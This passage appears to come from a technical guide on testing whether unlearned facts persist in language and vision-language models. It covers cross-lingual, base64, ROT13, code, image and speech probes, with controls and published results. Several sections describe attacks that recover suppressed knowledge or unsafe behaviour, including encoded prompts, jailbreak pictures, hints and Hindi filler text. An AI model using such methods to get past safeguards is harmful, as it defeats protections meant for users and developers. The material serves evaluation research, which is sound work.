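Shao and colleagues found a much smaller effect on average. They unlearned one version of each question and tested three others. Scores on the forget set changed by −3.7 to +1.6 points, so rewording rarely brought facts back. Rewording affected retained facts more, with gaps of up to 20.7 points in the language used for unlearning. An unlearned model can therefore fail a reworded question about a fact it was meant to keep, so failing one about a fact it was meant to forget is weaker evidence that the fact is gone.

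### A minimal grid of routes

When a model has learned and unlearned a fact in English, six routes are enough to separate these effects in one other language, here Hindi.

| Question | Answer | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, wording used for unlearning | English | Reference model | Whether unlearning worked where it was applied |
| English, reworded | English | English, original wording | Wording |
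| Native-script Hindi | English | English, reworded | Question language, including its script |
| Romanized Hindi | English | Native-script Hindi → English | Question script |
| English | Native-script Hindi | English → English | Answer language, including its script |
| Native-script Hindi | Native-script Hindi | Native-script Hindi → English | Answer language when the question is also in Hindi |

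With 40 questions and the usual three models, that makes 720 replies. The models should write their answers freely, and the tester should check that each reply follows the language instruction.

If the unlearned model gives a person's birthplace when the question is in Hindi and the answer is in English, but fails when both are in Hindi, it can still retrieve the fact but has trouble expressing it in Hindi. If the original model also fails when both are in Hindi, that trouble existed before unlearning. If the unlearned model reveals the birthplace only when the Hindi question is written in Latin letters, unlearning did not cover that script.

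When the training data contained the fact in several languages, the tester should also request answers in each of those.

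## Querying through ciphers, base64 and code

A tester can also disguise an English question by encoding it in base64 or a cipher, which makes the whole question unreadable to most people, or by formatting it as code, which keeps the key words but changes the text around them. Researchers have tested these methods on unlearned models far less than they have tested questions in other languages.

### What the model receives

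A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Common English words usually get a token each, and an invented surname such as Toland takes perhaps two or three. Unlearning on English questions adjusts the weights using those tokens. Here is the question about the invented novelist's birthplace in four forms:

| Form | Text | "Toland" becomes | "Tartu" would be |
|---|---|---|---|
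| English | Where was Mira Toland born? | Toland | Tartu |
| ROT13 | Jurer jnf Zven Gbynaq obea? | Gbynaq | Gnegh |
| Base64 | V2hlcmUgd2FzIE1pcmEgVG9sYW5kIGJvcm4/ | VG9sYW5k | VGFydHU= |
| Code | `author = {"name": "Mira Toland", "birthplace": "` | Toland | Tartu |

ROT13 is a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Toland" always becomes "Gbynaq". People use it in online forums to hide spoilers, as *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) explains, so it probably appears in models' training data. Tokenizers have few long tokens for such strings, so they break them into short fragments. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes using this to detect disguised prompts by counting the characters per token.

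Base64 takes three characters at a time and rewrites their 24 bits as four characters of six bits each, so the encoding of a name depends on where it falls in the sentence. In the table, Toland is VG9sYW5k. If the question drops the first name and becomes "Where was Toland born?", the surname falls within IFRvbGFuZCBi, which also encodes the space before it and the start of "born". Because Toland has no fixed encoding, the model can't simply memorise one and has to do at least some decoding.

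The code version needs no decoding because the name and the expected answer keep their ordinary spelling. The only change is that the prompt is no longer phrased as a question, so it works much like a fill-in-the-blank exercise.

### Decoding, retrieving and expressing

To answer an encoded question, the model has to decode it, retrieve the fact and express the answer. If d, r and e are the success rates of these steps, each measured on the cases where the previous one succeeded, the share of correct answers (apart from lucky guesses) is

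$$P(\text{correct}) = d \times r \times e$$

Suppose a model decodes 10% of the base64 questions and can express every answer. The model would score at most 10% even if unlearning did nothing. A tester might read a score of 8% as successful forgetting, although the model retrieved the fact for 80% of the questions it decoded.

The first control is decoding accuracy. The tester asks the model to write out the decoded question without answering it, then checks the name letter by letter, because a model can recover "Where was … born?" and still turn Toland into Roland. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on harmless text and found that they could decode only ciphers common in training data. They failed on Bacon's cipher, which is simple but rare in such data and multiplied the number of tokens by 7.93. Those models date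 from 2024, and stronger ones may do better, but most unlearning experiments use much smaller models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

Code that is partly encrypted needs its own decoding check. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) asked models to find IP addresses in source code. The models did well when the addresses were in plain text but failed when they were encrypted, even though the code contained the key and the decryption routine.

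The second control is a set of encoded questions about retained facts, which shows whether the unlearned model can still complete all three steps for facts it was supposed to keep. Decoding accuracy alone can't show this, because a model might write out the decoded text correctly but be unable to decode and answer in one go. The third control is the original model's score on the encoded forget-set questions, reported alongside the reference model's score, as on any other surface.

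Expressing the answer is a problem mainly when the tester wants it encoded too. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports failed attempts to make four open models, including Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1, reason legibly in ROT13 about the capital of Hawaii, though Claude 3.5 Haiku managed it. A wrong answer in ROT13 is therefore almost no evidence of forgetting for the small models in most unlearning studies. The tester can ask for the answer in English, or offer four options and ask for a letter.

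### Why writing out the question changes the test

Many models, when they receive a base64 question, first write "This decodes to: Where was Mira Toland born?" and then answer. Because a language model predicts each new token from all the text so far, including its own, it is then answering the same English tokens that unlearning used. If it fails, that is only weak evidence that the encoded question could not have reached the fact by another path.

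When a model decodes a question and answers it correctly, that doesn't clearly show that the encoding recovered the knowledge. The model may have answered because of the unusual text before the question, or because its reply began helpfully instead of with a refusal. The tester can check this by giving the model the same preamble followed by the question already decoded into English.

It helps to run two versions of each encoded question, one that tells the model to decode first and one that allows only the answer. The answer-only version is the one that tests whether the model can respond to the encoded text directly, but it is harder, so the original model needs a separate score on each version. Models trained to reason at length need extra care because they may decode the question in their reasoning even when the final reply contains only the answer.

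### How much direct evidence exists

No one seems to have published an experiment that asks an unlearned model questions in base64 or cipher, with or without these controls. Many studies have used encoded prompts to get past refusal training, but they can't show whether such prompts recover unlearned knowledge, because refusal training doesn't try to remove knowledge.

The closest direct test comes from Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They made models unlearn 25 facts on each of four real topics, such as the Challenger disaster, and trained them on many phrasings of each question. They then asked about the facts in altered forms, including leetspeak (which replaces letters with similar-looking digits), scrambled text and random capitals. The same group also contained French and Spanish translations, role-play and other jailbreaks. A fact counts as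 known if any version of the question reveals it. These are the percentages for Llama-3.2-3B after it had unlearned all four topics at once:

| Model | Direct questions | Reverse questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 | 91 | 64 |
| Gradient difference | 8 | 23 | 4 |
| NPO | 2 | 26 | 8 |
| PDU | 17 | 46 | 16 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 3 | 2 |

PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, and the two JensUn methods train the model to refuse. Reverse questions give the fact and ask for the topic.

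With JensUn, the altered questions revealed seven facts that none of the direct phrasings had. The results pool all the alterations, so we can't tell whether leetspeak or French was responsible. Because one success in any form is enough, leetspeak alone revealed at most 7% of the facts with JensUn and 8% with NPO. The original model's 64% is also pooled, so it is only an upper limit on how many facts that model could give when asked in leetspeak. If it could answer only a few of the leetspeak questions, low rates after unlearning were inevitable.

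For most methods in the table, reverse questions in plain English revealed more than the altered questions did. A tester with limited time should probably try reverse questions before any cipher.

### Hiding the name

Some unlearning seems to be tied to particular words, which no longer appear in a prompt once it is encoded. Peleg and colleagues found this dependence on particular words with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's hidden states on the text to be forgotten. After RMU training on direct questions about the Challenger disaster, the model could no longer identify the first letter to appear twice in the word "Challenger" and repeated the word "Answer" instead. It responded this way to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to "challenger" in lower case.

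The same model revealed only 1 of the 25 facts when direct questions named the disaster. Adding indirect questions, which identify the disaster by clues such as its date, raised the number to 20, compared with 23 for the original model. An encoded question might get past this form of RMU just as easily if it doesn't recreate the internal pattern for the capitalised name. This prediction applies to the answer-only test, because a model that writes out the decoded question would reproduce the capitalised name.

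*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested a seemingly milder way to hide words, replacing them with variables in the WMDP biology questions. A harmless equivalent would let X stand for Mira Toland and then ask where X was born. This didn't help against RMU: accuracy fell from 0.143 to 0.123. Both figures are below the 0.25 expected from guessing, which is possible because only about 40% of the RMU model's replies were one of the four answer letters.

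This is consistent with the Challenger result. A question with variables can be answered only if the prompt defines them, so the prompt presumably still contains the revealing words. The WMDP forget set also covers a whole field and its vocabulary, so there is no single name to hide. The WMDP result is evidence that code recovers little when it merely assigns a plain-text name to a variable, but it isn't evidence about code in which the name itself is encoded.

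The study covered eight unlearning methods and three model families, with rewordings that included poems, conversations and translations. The rewordings hardly changed accuracy for most methods. Four of these methods, including gradient difference and a version of RMU with adversarial training, had also reduced the models' general ability, so some of their apparent robustness may come from that damage.

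The exception was ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), for which adding irrelevant Hindi text before the question restored most of the lost accuracy. English and Latin filler had no comparable effect. The biology question itself stayed in plain English, so the model had nothing to decode. The Hindi text alone disrupted the suppression, perhaps because of how Hindi breaks into tokens, though the researchers do not identify the cause.

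Base64 text also breaks into unusual tokens, so it could have the same effect on a method like ELM. In that case, a leak would not show that the model had reached the fact through the encoded question. A tester can check for this by putting an irrelevant encoded sentence before the question in plain English and seeing whether the fact comes back.

### Answers in tokens that unlearning never touched

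An encoded answer, such as Gnegh for Tartu in ROT13, consists of tokens whose probability unlearning never directly lowered. The closest evidence on whether this matters comes from multiple-choice questions. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) applied four unlearning methods to knowledge about famous people and measured how much each reduced the probability of the right answer.

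Training on refusals reduced performance by 58% on plain questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent on ordinary text about the person reduced it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank and 20% on multiple choice. The paper attributes gradient ascent's weaker effect on multiple choice to the answer tokens. Training had made "1947" less likely after text about Stephen King, but it had never penalised the letter A, which stands for 1947 when that is the first option.

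Part of the difference comes from the multiple-choice format. With four options, random guessing still gives the correct letter a probability of about 0.25. Complete forgetting would reduce an original probability of 0.75 by only 67%, and one of 0.50 by only 50%. The 20% reduction from gradient ascent is therefore closer to complete forgetting than it looks, but the 5% reduction from refusal training is small even by this measure.

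Ye and colleagues built these tasks into a benchmark called ORT, which covers 200 people and tests retained knowledge in the same forms. Some questions lead the model to produce the answer in smaller pieces than usual. For example, it might write Tartu as "Tar" and "tu" if unlearning had lowered the probability of a single token for the whole word. They report that unlearning often depended on the form of the question in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Writing an answer in ROT13 or base64 changes its tokens even more. We should therefore expect methods that lower the probability of particular answer tokens to leak more when the answer is encoded, provided the model can write the encoding.

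Gupta and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their adversarial prompts, none of which used an encoding. Multiple choice had the lowest success rates, 45% to 70%, well below the direct prompts. The scoring could explain the conflict. Their judge rates how much of the reference answer a reply reveals, so a bare "B" might count as no leak even if B is right. They also give only an average for the original model, so it may also have done worse on multiple choice.

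Multiple-choice questions are still useful when the question is encoded. The model has to decode the question and retrieve the fact, but it can answer with a single letter instead of writing the suppressed word or encoding its answer. The tester should shuffle the options and correct for guessing.

### Code and other changes of format

Since a code-formatted question leaves a blank to fill, TOFU questions recast in other formats are its closest relatives. Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, rewrote the benchmark in five ways:

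- Multiple choice offers several answers to the original question.
- Cloze removes a name or other detail near the end of a sentence.
- Analogy gives one author's name and birthplace, then another author's name, and asks for the missing place.
- Odd-one-out mixes an author from one set with authors from the other and asks which doesn't belong.
- Comprehension supplies the facts in the prompt and asks about them.

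They taught Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 the facts as ordinary questions and answers, then applied gradient ascent, gradient difference or a variant that keeps outputs on retained facts close to the original model's. The unlearned Llama model scored far below the original on ordinary questions, but on cloze prompts it stayed closer to the original and well above a base model that had never seen TOFU. The base model is a weak substitute for a reference model, but the smaller drop on cloze is measured against the original model and doesn't depend on it.

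Comprehension scores also fell, even though the prompt contained the answer. Including the answer in the prompt is a good extra control for encoded questions. If a model can't report that Toland was born in Tartu when the prompt states it, the model is failing to read the prompt or express the answer, and its other failures are little evidence of whether it retains the fact.

*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used these formats again to test six methods. The paper's own method, NSRU, trains the model to give a prepared safe reply and restricts weight changes to directions that have little effect on retained facts. The cloze results show why encoded tests should also include retained facts. Each figure is the probability of the right answer.

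| Method | Forgotten facts | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | about 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| RMU | 0.0014 | 0.0056 |
| NPO | 0.0050 | 0.0169 |
| NSRU | 0.000014 | 0.0879 |

Gradient ascent wiped out the retained facts along with the ones it was meant to remove. NPO leaves retained answers only about three times as likely as forgotten ones. With NSRU the ratio is about 6,000, which is good evidence that it suppressed the chosen facts even in a format it wasn't trained on. However, the comparison doesn't include cloze scores for the original model, and even 0.0879 is a low score.

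The odd-one-out scores are less useful. Ju and colleagues treat a low score on the forget set as good, whereas Joshi and colleagues expected the score to rise as unlearning made the two groups of authors distinguishable. All six methods scored between 0.21 and 0.35, so there may be little to interpret either way.

Unlearning doesn't reliably work best when the test resembles the forget set. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) used NPO to unlearn the Harry Potter books and tested the model on 500 questions. Training on raw book text lowered its score from 40 to 27, while training on questions and answers lowered it only to 34. When they added a penalty for drifting from the original model on retained data, the order reversed, and the model scored 34 after training on book text and 26 after training on questions and answers. These runs don't isolate the effect of format, because the number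 of training passes also differed and the question-trained model with the penalty lost most of its retained knowledge.

The cloze results make it plausible that code prompts could recover forgotten facts when a developer has used gradient ascent or gradient difference on questions alone. The ORT results make this plausible for refusal training too. NSRU's result suggests that such leaks are avoidable. None of these experiments required the model to decode anything, so they don't measure how often base64 or ROT13 would recover a forgotten fact.

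## Querying multimodal models through images

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so a user can ask about Mira Toland without typing her name, by uploading her portrait and asking where this person was born. Unlike a base64 question, which contains her name in encoded form, the portrait doesn't contain her name at all, so unlearning on written questions about Toland may have no effect on the portrait question. Cross-modal transfer is the degree to which unlearning carries over between text-only questions and questions with an image.

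### How an image reaches the language model

Most of these models attach a vision component to an ordinary language model. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, write the design as

$$e_I = V(x_I), \qquad e_{IT} = P(e_I), \qquad y = L(e_T,\, e_{IT})$$

The encoder V turns the picture x_I into numbers that describe its content. The projector P converts these into the kind of vectors the language model L uses for words. L processes them together with e_T, the vectors for the typed question, and writes the answer y.

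In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) compare three ways of connecting an image encoder to a language model. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network as its projector. InstructBLIP reduces each image to 32 vectors. IDEFICS has extra layers throughout the language model that repeatedly feed in image information.

In all three designs, the language model writes the answer. If Toland's birthplace is stored in its layers, changing those layers could affect both typed questions and portrait questions. But to answer a portrait question, the model has to recognise her face before it can recall where she was born, and unlearning that depends on the tokens of her name may never take effect. The model may also have learned some facts directly from captioned photos.

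Models often fail to recall a fact about a person from a photo, even when nothing has been unlearned. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, to name 100 invented people from photos and to give a "favourite number" for each name. It did both almost perfectly, but when given a new photo of one of these people and asked for the number, it was right only 65% of the time. Photo questions therefore need their own baseline score, measured on the model before unlearning.

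### Three different image tests

| Unlearning used | The tester sends | Control on the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Toland's portrait and "Where was this person born?" | Can it recognise her in this photo? |
| Text | A picture of the sentence "Where was Mira Toland born?" | Can it read the sentence? |
| Images | "Where was Mira Toland born?" as typed text | Can it answer the typed question? |

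Showing the model a portrait tests whether it can retrieve the unlearned fact from the person's face. An image of the written question contains the same words as the typed version, so it needs the same precautions as an encoded question.

A typed question about the person shows whether unlearning with images removed the fact or only the model's ability to recognise the face. This test is unnecessary when a developer has changed only the image encoder, because typed questions don't pass through it and the model will answer them exactly as before.

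### The claim that text is enough

Chakraborty and colleagues argued in 2024 that unlearning with text alone could make a vision-language model safe, because all inputs end up in the language model. They used written examples to train LLaVA-1.5-7B to refuse harmful requests instead of answering them, changing only the language model's weights. The success rates of two sets of attacks combining images with text fell from 75.7% to 7.5% and from 37.5% to 1.8%, as judged by Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. Unlearning with images lowered the rates only to 28.5% and 21.0%, and the researchers estimate that this method could take up to six times as much computing.

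The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of unlearning used different requests. The image version used FigStep, a set of pictures of written instructions, which may explain its poor result. When the researchers used images for ordinary refusal training instead of unlearning, the first attack still succeeded 61.1% of the time after training on FigStep, but only 7.9% after training on a more varied image set.

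A model can also learn to refuse harmful requests without losing any knowledge. *CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) made a similar objection and introduced a test for facts about people. The researchers gave the invented TOFU authors computer-generated faces, producing 3,770 captioned pictures, and trained a LLaVA model on the pictures and the biographies. They made it unlearn some of the authors using text, pictures or both. The table gives a combined score for each model's knowledge of those authors, based on image questions and captions. The original model scored 0.35 and the reference model 0.19.

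| Method | Unlearned with text | With pictures | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| LLMU | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

When unlearning used text alone, three of these four methods produced no forgetting on the image test. The fourth, NPO, closed a little over a third of the gap between the original and reference models. Dontsov and colleagues recommend unlearning with both text and images, but this isn't consistently better. DPO did better with images alone, and NPO with both also reduced the score for retained authors to zero.

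### Real people and places, in both directions

In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, using facts that models had already learned in pretraining. They chose 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects, keeping only those that two families of models could recognise both by name and from each of two photos. They wrote passages stating facts about each subject, then made an image version by replacing the name with a phrase such as "the person in the picture". They wrote each test question in both versions too. They tested with a different photo from the one used for unlearning, so the model couldn't pass by forgetting one particular picture.

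The table shows accuracy before and after NPO on Qwen3-VL-8B, with all weights open to change.

| Unlearned with | Asked with | Facts to forget | Facts to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Name | 85.1 → 49.8 | 82.3 → 67.4 |
| Text | Photo | 82.6 → 71.0 | 80.8 → 68.9 |
| Images | Photo | 82.6 → 45.2 | 80.8 → 66.1 |
| Images | Name | 85.1 → 62.9 | 82.3 → 69.8 |

Unlearning with text reduced accuracy on typed questions by 41% of its starting value, but accuracy on photo questions by only 14%. Unlearning with images reduced accuracy by 45% on photo questions and 26% on typed ones. The two versions were about equally effective on the kind of question used in their training, so unequal amounts of training don't explain why unlearning with images transferred better. The pattern was the same with three other methods and with a larger model of 32 billion parameters.

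Text-only unlearning looks even worse when the retained facts are considered. On photo questions, accuracy fell by 11.6 points for the facts to forget and 11.9 for the facts to retain, so general damage could account for the whole drop. Across the four methods, each run with full training and with a lighter form that adds small trainable matrices (LoRA), the facts to forget never lost more than 2.6 points beyond what the retained facts lost. Unlearning with images did have a targeted effect on typed questions, where the facts to forget lost 1 to 11 points more than the retained facts. The retained facts concern related subjects, so some of their losses may be spillover from the targeted forgetting.

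After text-only NPO, the model answered a typed question about Taylor Swift's birthplace with "I don't know the exact location", but it correctly answered West Reading when shown a photo instead.

Without a reference model for these facts, we can't tell how much of the remaining 45% to 50% accuracy on same-form questions comes from guessing. But the difference between photo and typed questions is large enough to show that a text-only test can badly overstate forgetting.

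### It matters how the model learned the face

Wen and colleagues trained copies of Gemma to name the 100 invented people from only one kind of input, either photos or written descriptions of their appearance. To make the copies unlearn the names, they trained them further with a different name for each person, because gradient ascent had damaged the model too much. They then measured how often the copies still gave the old names.

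When the model had learned from photos, unlearning with descriptions mostly lowered accuracy on questions that used descriptions, and accuracy on questions that used photos barely fell. When the model had learned from descriptions, unlearning with photos likewise lowered accuracy less on description questions than on photo questions. But when unlearning used the same form as the original training, accuracy on both kinds of question fell by about the same proportion.

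Similarly, when a model learns a fact in several languages, it can often still recall the fact in one language after unlearning it in another. For a public figure, the training data probably contains both articles and captioned photos, so unlearning should cover both. The experiment is limited, though, because giving a description a new name doesn't contradict the old link between a photo and a name, so training creates little pressure to change that link. Methods that penalise the old answer might transfer better.

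### When the question itself is a picture

Balaji and colleagues tested pictures of text on the three model designs described above. They used gradient ascent and refusal training on 1,500 written examples to make the models unlearn harmful requests. The attack success rate on 500 FigStep pictures then fell below 5% for every model, in line with the 2024 claim. But on 90 new pictures in eleven styles, including role-play and obfuscated text, 58% to 69% of replies contained no refusal phrase.

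The researchers describe this as recovery of most of the unlearned behaviour, but a reply without a refusal phrase may be gibberish. Llama Guard flagged only 16% of LLaVA's replies as unsafe, 19% of InstructBLIP's and 39% of IDEFICS's. Those figures are probably too low, because in a sample of replies labelled by three people, Llama Guard missed 49% of the unsafe ones, and 74% of the unsafe ones from unlearned models. The comparison lacks the original models' scores on the 90 pictures, so it doesn't show how much protection unlearning still gave.

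Both sets consist of pictures of text, so the contrast comes from their style, wording or topics. A tester who tries only one plain layout could miss a leak. However, these experiments are about refusals, and there seems to be no published test of whether pictures of text bring back unlearned facts.

In the reverse test, the researchers used harmful requests with images for unlearning, then typed 72 requests on the same topics. Each cell gives the share of replies without a refusal phrase, then the share that Llama Guard flagged.

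| Model | Before | Ordinary unlearning | CrossInf |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73.6% / 36.1% | 40.3% / 13.9% | 43.1% / 1.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 95.2% / 15.3% | 3.1% / 2.8% | 5.9% / 0% |
| IDEFICS | 100% / 31.9% | 31.9% / 9.7% | 27.8% / 0% |

Here unlearning transfers better from text to images than from images to text, the reverse of the result for real-world facts. This is probably partly because a FigStep picture contains the words of the request, so a refusal learned from text can apply once the model has read them. A portrait contains no words that could trigger such a refusal.

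CrossInf, the remedy in the last column, applies unlearning only to the parts of the language model that seem to connect the two kinds of input. A part, or block, is one component of one layer. For each block b, the method compares the changes that forget examples call for with those that a few examples in the other form call for:

$$S_b = \sum_{i,j}\left|\,g_{i,b}^{\text{other}}\; C_b^{-1}\; \big(g_{j,b}^{\text{forget}}\big)^{\top}\right|$$

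Each g summarises how strongly one example affects the update to the block's weights, and C_b adjusts for the usual size of this effect among forget examples. The method trains the highest-scoring blocks and freezes the rest. It needs some examples in the other form, but only to compute the scores, which took less than two minutes per model.

CrossInf nearly eliminated unsafe replies to typed requests, as measured by Llama Guard. For LLaVA, flagged replies fell from ten to one out of 72. But the share of replies without a refusal hardly changed, and Llama Guard misses many unsafe replies from unlearned models, so the improvement may be smaller than it appears.

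The gains on pictures of text also depend on how many blocks the method trains. The researchers chose the top 50% of blocks for LLaVA and the top 30% for IDEFICS and InstructBLIP, but for the picture test they report whichever setting worked best. At the chosen percentages, the share of replies without a refusal fell from 69% to 63% for LLaVA and from 64% to 22% for IDEFICS, and rose from 58% to 64% for InstructBLIP.

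### Recognising a face without naming it

An unlearned model may fail to name someone in a photo but still answer "yes" when asked whether the photo shows that person. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia et al., 2026) tested this with 13 unlearning methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The model had to forget three celebrities and retain seven. This table shows some of the results, converted to the share of photos the model got right.

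| Method | Forgotten people: named | Forgotten people: "yes" to the right name | Retained people: named |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77% | 98% | 81% |
| SimNPO | 0.3% | 85% | 1% |
| RAZOR | 6% | 93% | 40% |
| MMUnlearner | 0% | 41% | 87% |
| HFRU | 0.3% | 4% | 99% |

RAZOR looks successful if the tester only asks for names, but when the tester suggested the right name, the model accepted it for 93% of the photos. The correct answer to these questions appears to have always been "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" would also score highly. Asking about wrong names too would help show whether the model recognizes the photos or just agrees with the suggested name.

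HFRU did best in this table. It trains only the image encoder, penalising replies that contain the forgotten person's name. Typed questions bypass the encoder, so HFRU can't remove biographical facts from the language model. It suits a request to stop recognising someone's face, but not one to delete everything the model knows about them.

Lin and colleagues also gave the models hints, such as that Alex Ferguson was a veteran football coach. With hints, the model unlearned with RMU named the person in 79% of photos of forgotten people, up from 46%. But it also improved from 41% to 80% on retained people, so the hints seem to have helped the damaged model generally. The hints also narrow down the possible answers, and the original model named more people with them too.

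Further training on photos of the forgotten people restored their names for most unlearning methods. For SLUG, 1% of the photos was enough to undo more than 80 points of forgetting, while MMUnlearner resisted until the researchers used about half the photos. Training on unrelated pictures didn't restore the names. The training on the people's photos supplied the names again, and there were only three to learn, so a model that had never known these people would have been a useful control.

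### Choosing what to unlearn with

Two remedies try to extend unlearning to images without simply using the image version of every example. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, start from the same weakness in text-only unlearning. On sets of hateful and COVID-related memes, text-only unlearning could lower accuracy on the target memes when the model saw only their text, but the model often classified them correctly again when it also saw the images.

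Their method prepares the language model in advance so that later text-only unlearning will also work with images:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{full model}}\big(U_z^{K}(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

The researchers run text-only unlearning on the language model for one target, then put the model back into the full system and measure forgetting and retention with images. To improve the result, they adjust the weights the model had before unlearning, and they repeat the process with different targets. Afterwards, handling a deletion request requires only text.

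On the Hateful Memes dataset, an InternVL model's accuracy on the target memes with images was 18.2% with this method and 73.3% with NPO. The lower score may not mean better forgetting, because each meme is either hateful or not, and a model that is right 18% of the time gives the wrong label far more often than chance. The prepared model scored 74.1% on ordinary held-out memes, and a model that had never trained on the target memes would probably score closer to that, unless those memes are unusually hard. The method seems to have taught the model wrong answers, which is the over-suppression that also occurs in language tests.

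Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, ask how much of the forget set should consist of images. They rewrote examples from VLGuard, a set of safe and unsafe questions about images, so that a caption could replace the image. They then tried to remove the unsafe behaviour from LLaVA-1.5-7B by unlearning with different mixtures of image and caption examples. The table gives the share of requests that the model refused or answered irrelevantly, which should be high for unsafe requests and low for safe ones.

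| Forget examples | Unsafe requests | Safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 10.6% |
| 1,000 with pictures | 35.3% | 15.9% |
| 1,000 with captions | 58.8% | 26.0% |
| 500 with pictures, 500 with captions | 46.6% | 16.8% |
| 500 with pictures, 1,000 with captions | 97.5% | 35.1% |

The researchers conclude that mixtures with plenty of text work best. On VLGuard, however, the best mixture also had more examples. With 1,000 examples in total, captions alone suppressed unsafe replies better than an even mixture, but they also impaired replies to safe requests more. The COVID meme results support mixing more strongly. Using 50 memes with pictures and 150 as text lowered accuracy on the target memes to 22.7%, again below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Using 250 examples in a single form left accuracy at 71% or more.

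Their method, ModRoute, measures how strongly the unlearning loss responds to small changes in each picture's pixels, then substitutes captions for the pictures where the response is strongest. Replacing half of the pictures this way on VLGuard raised the share for unsafe requests to 97.6%, with 30.5% for safe ones, and did far better overall than replacing a random half. Yao and colleagues caution that their findings apply mainly to behaviour that text can express. A caption such as "a woman with grey hair" doesn't identify Toland, so removing the link between her face and her biography would still require pictures of her.

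### Speech

Some models also accept audio. A spoken question about Toland is like a picture of the written question, and a recording of her voice is like her portrait. Early research on unlearning in these models mostly concerns other problems.

*Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (Liu, 2026) reduced leaks of private information in answers to spoken questions by up to 80%, using methods including gradient ascent and refusal training. *QR-Erase* (2026) lowered Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on a forget set of voice recordings from 94.4% to 15.7%, while accuracy on the retained recordings was 86.3%. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) aims to remove traces of a speaker from speech transcription systems without making that person's speech harder to transcribe.

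None of these results shows whether facts unlearned through text can be recovered by asking aloud. A tester can adapt the image controls to speech by checking that the model transcribes the spoken question correctly, especially the name, and then comparing its answer with its answer to the typed question.

### An order of tests for a model that accepts images

1. Run the original model on every form of question, along with a reference model if one exists. Check that the original recognises each person in the test photos and can read pictures of text. Leave out subjects it doesn't recognise.
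2. Ask the unlearned model typed questions that name the person. If unlearning used only images, this is already a cross-modal test, and a correct answer means that the fact remains even if the model no longer recognises the face.
3. Ask the same questions with photos that unlearning didn't use. Include retained people, and compare the two drops in accuracy before attributing any loss to forgetting.
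4. Ask the model to name the person in each photo, then offer right and wrong names for it to accept or reject. This separates failure to recognise the face from failure to recall the fact.
5. Show the typed questions as pictures in several layouts and styles. Run one version that asks for the answer alone and another that asks the model to transcribe the question first.
6. Add hints about the person's job or appearance, and give the same hints to the original and reference models.
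7. If the model accepts audio, repeat the typed questions as speech.

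## Finding where the fact remains inside the model

If a model still reveals Mira Toland's birthplace in Hindi after unlearning it in English, a developer who wants to remove the fact needs to know whether the weights store one copy that is blocked in English or several copies in different languages, because each case needs a different fix.

### Three explanations of a leak

A leak could occur because unlearning in English only blocks the output. The model would have a single store of facts for all languages, which unlearning would leave unchanged. It would still retrieve "Tartu" for an English question, but its last layers would no longer turn it into an answer.

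Alternatively, the model may store the fact partly separately for each language, perhaps because its training data discussed Toland in both. Unlearning in English would then damage only the copy the model uses to answer English questions.

The model might also store the fact in one place that English and Hindi questions reach by separate lookup paths. Unlearning in English would break the English path, so the model would not retrieve the fact for an English question.

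| Test | Blocked output | Separate stores | Separate lookup paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the answer in the middle layers during an English question | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Correct only the last layers | English answer returns | No effect | No effect |
| Teach the fact in English only, unlearn it in English, ask in Hindi | Can leak | Shouldn't leak | Can leak |
| Repair the way English questions reach facts | No effect | No effect | English answer returns |

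These explanations can be true together. A model could store one copy of some facts and several of others, and different unlearning methods could do different kinds of damage.

### Evidence for a shared concept space

Two of the explanations require a store that all languages share. Early evidence for something like it came from Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, who studied Llama-2 with a technique called the logit lens. A language model normally multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state h at an earlier layer j:

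$$p^{(j)} = \text{softmax}\big(U h^{(j)}\big)$$

The result is the word the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

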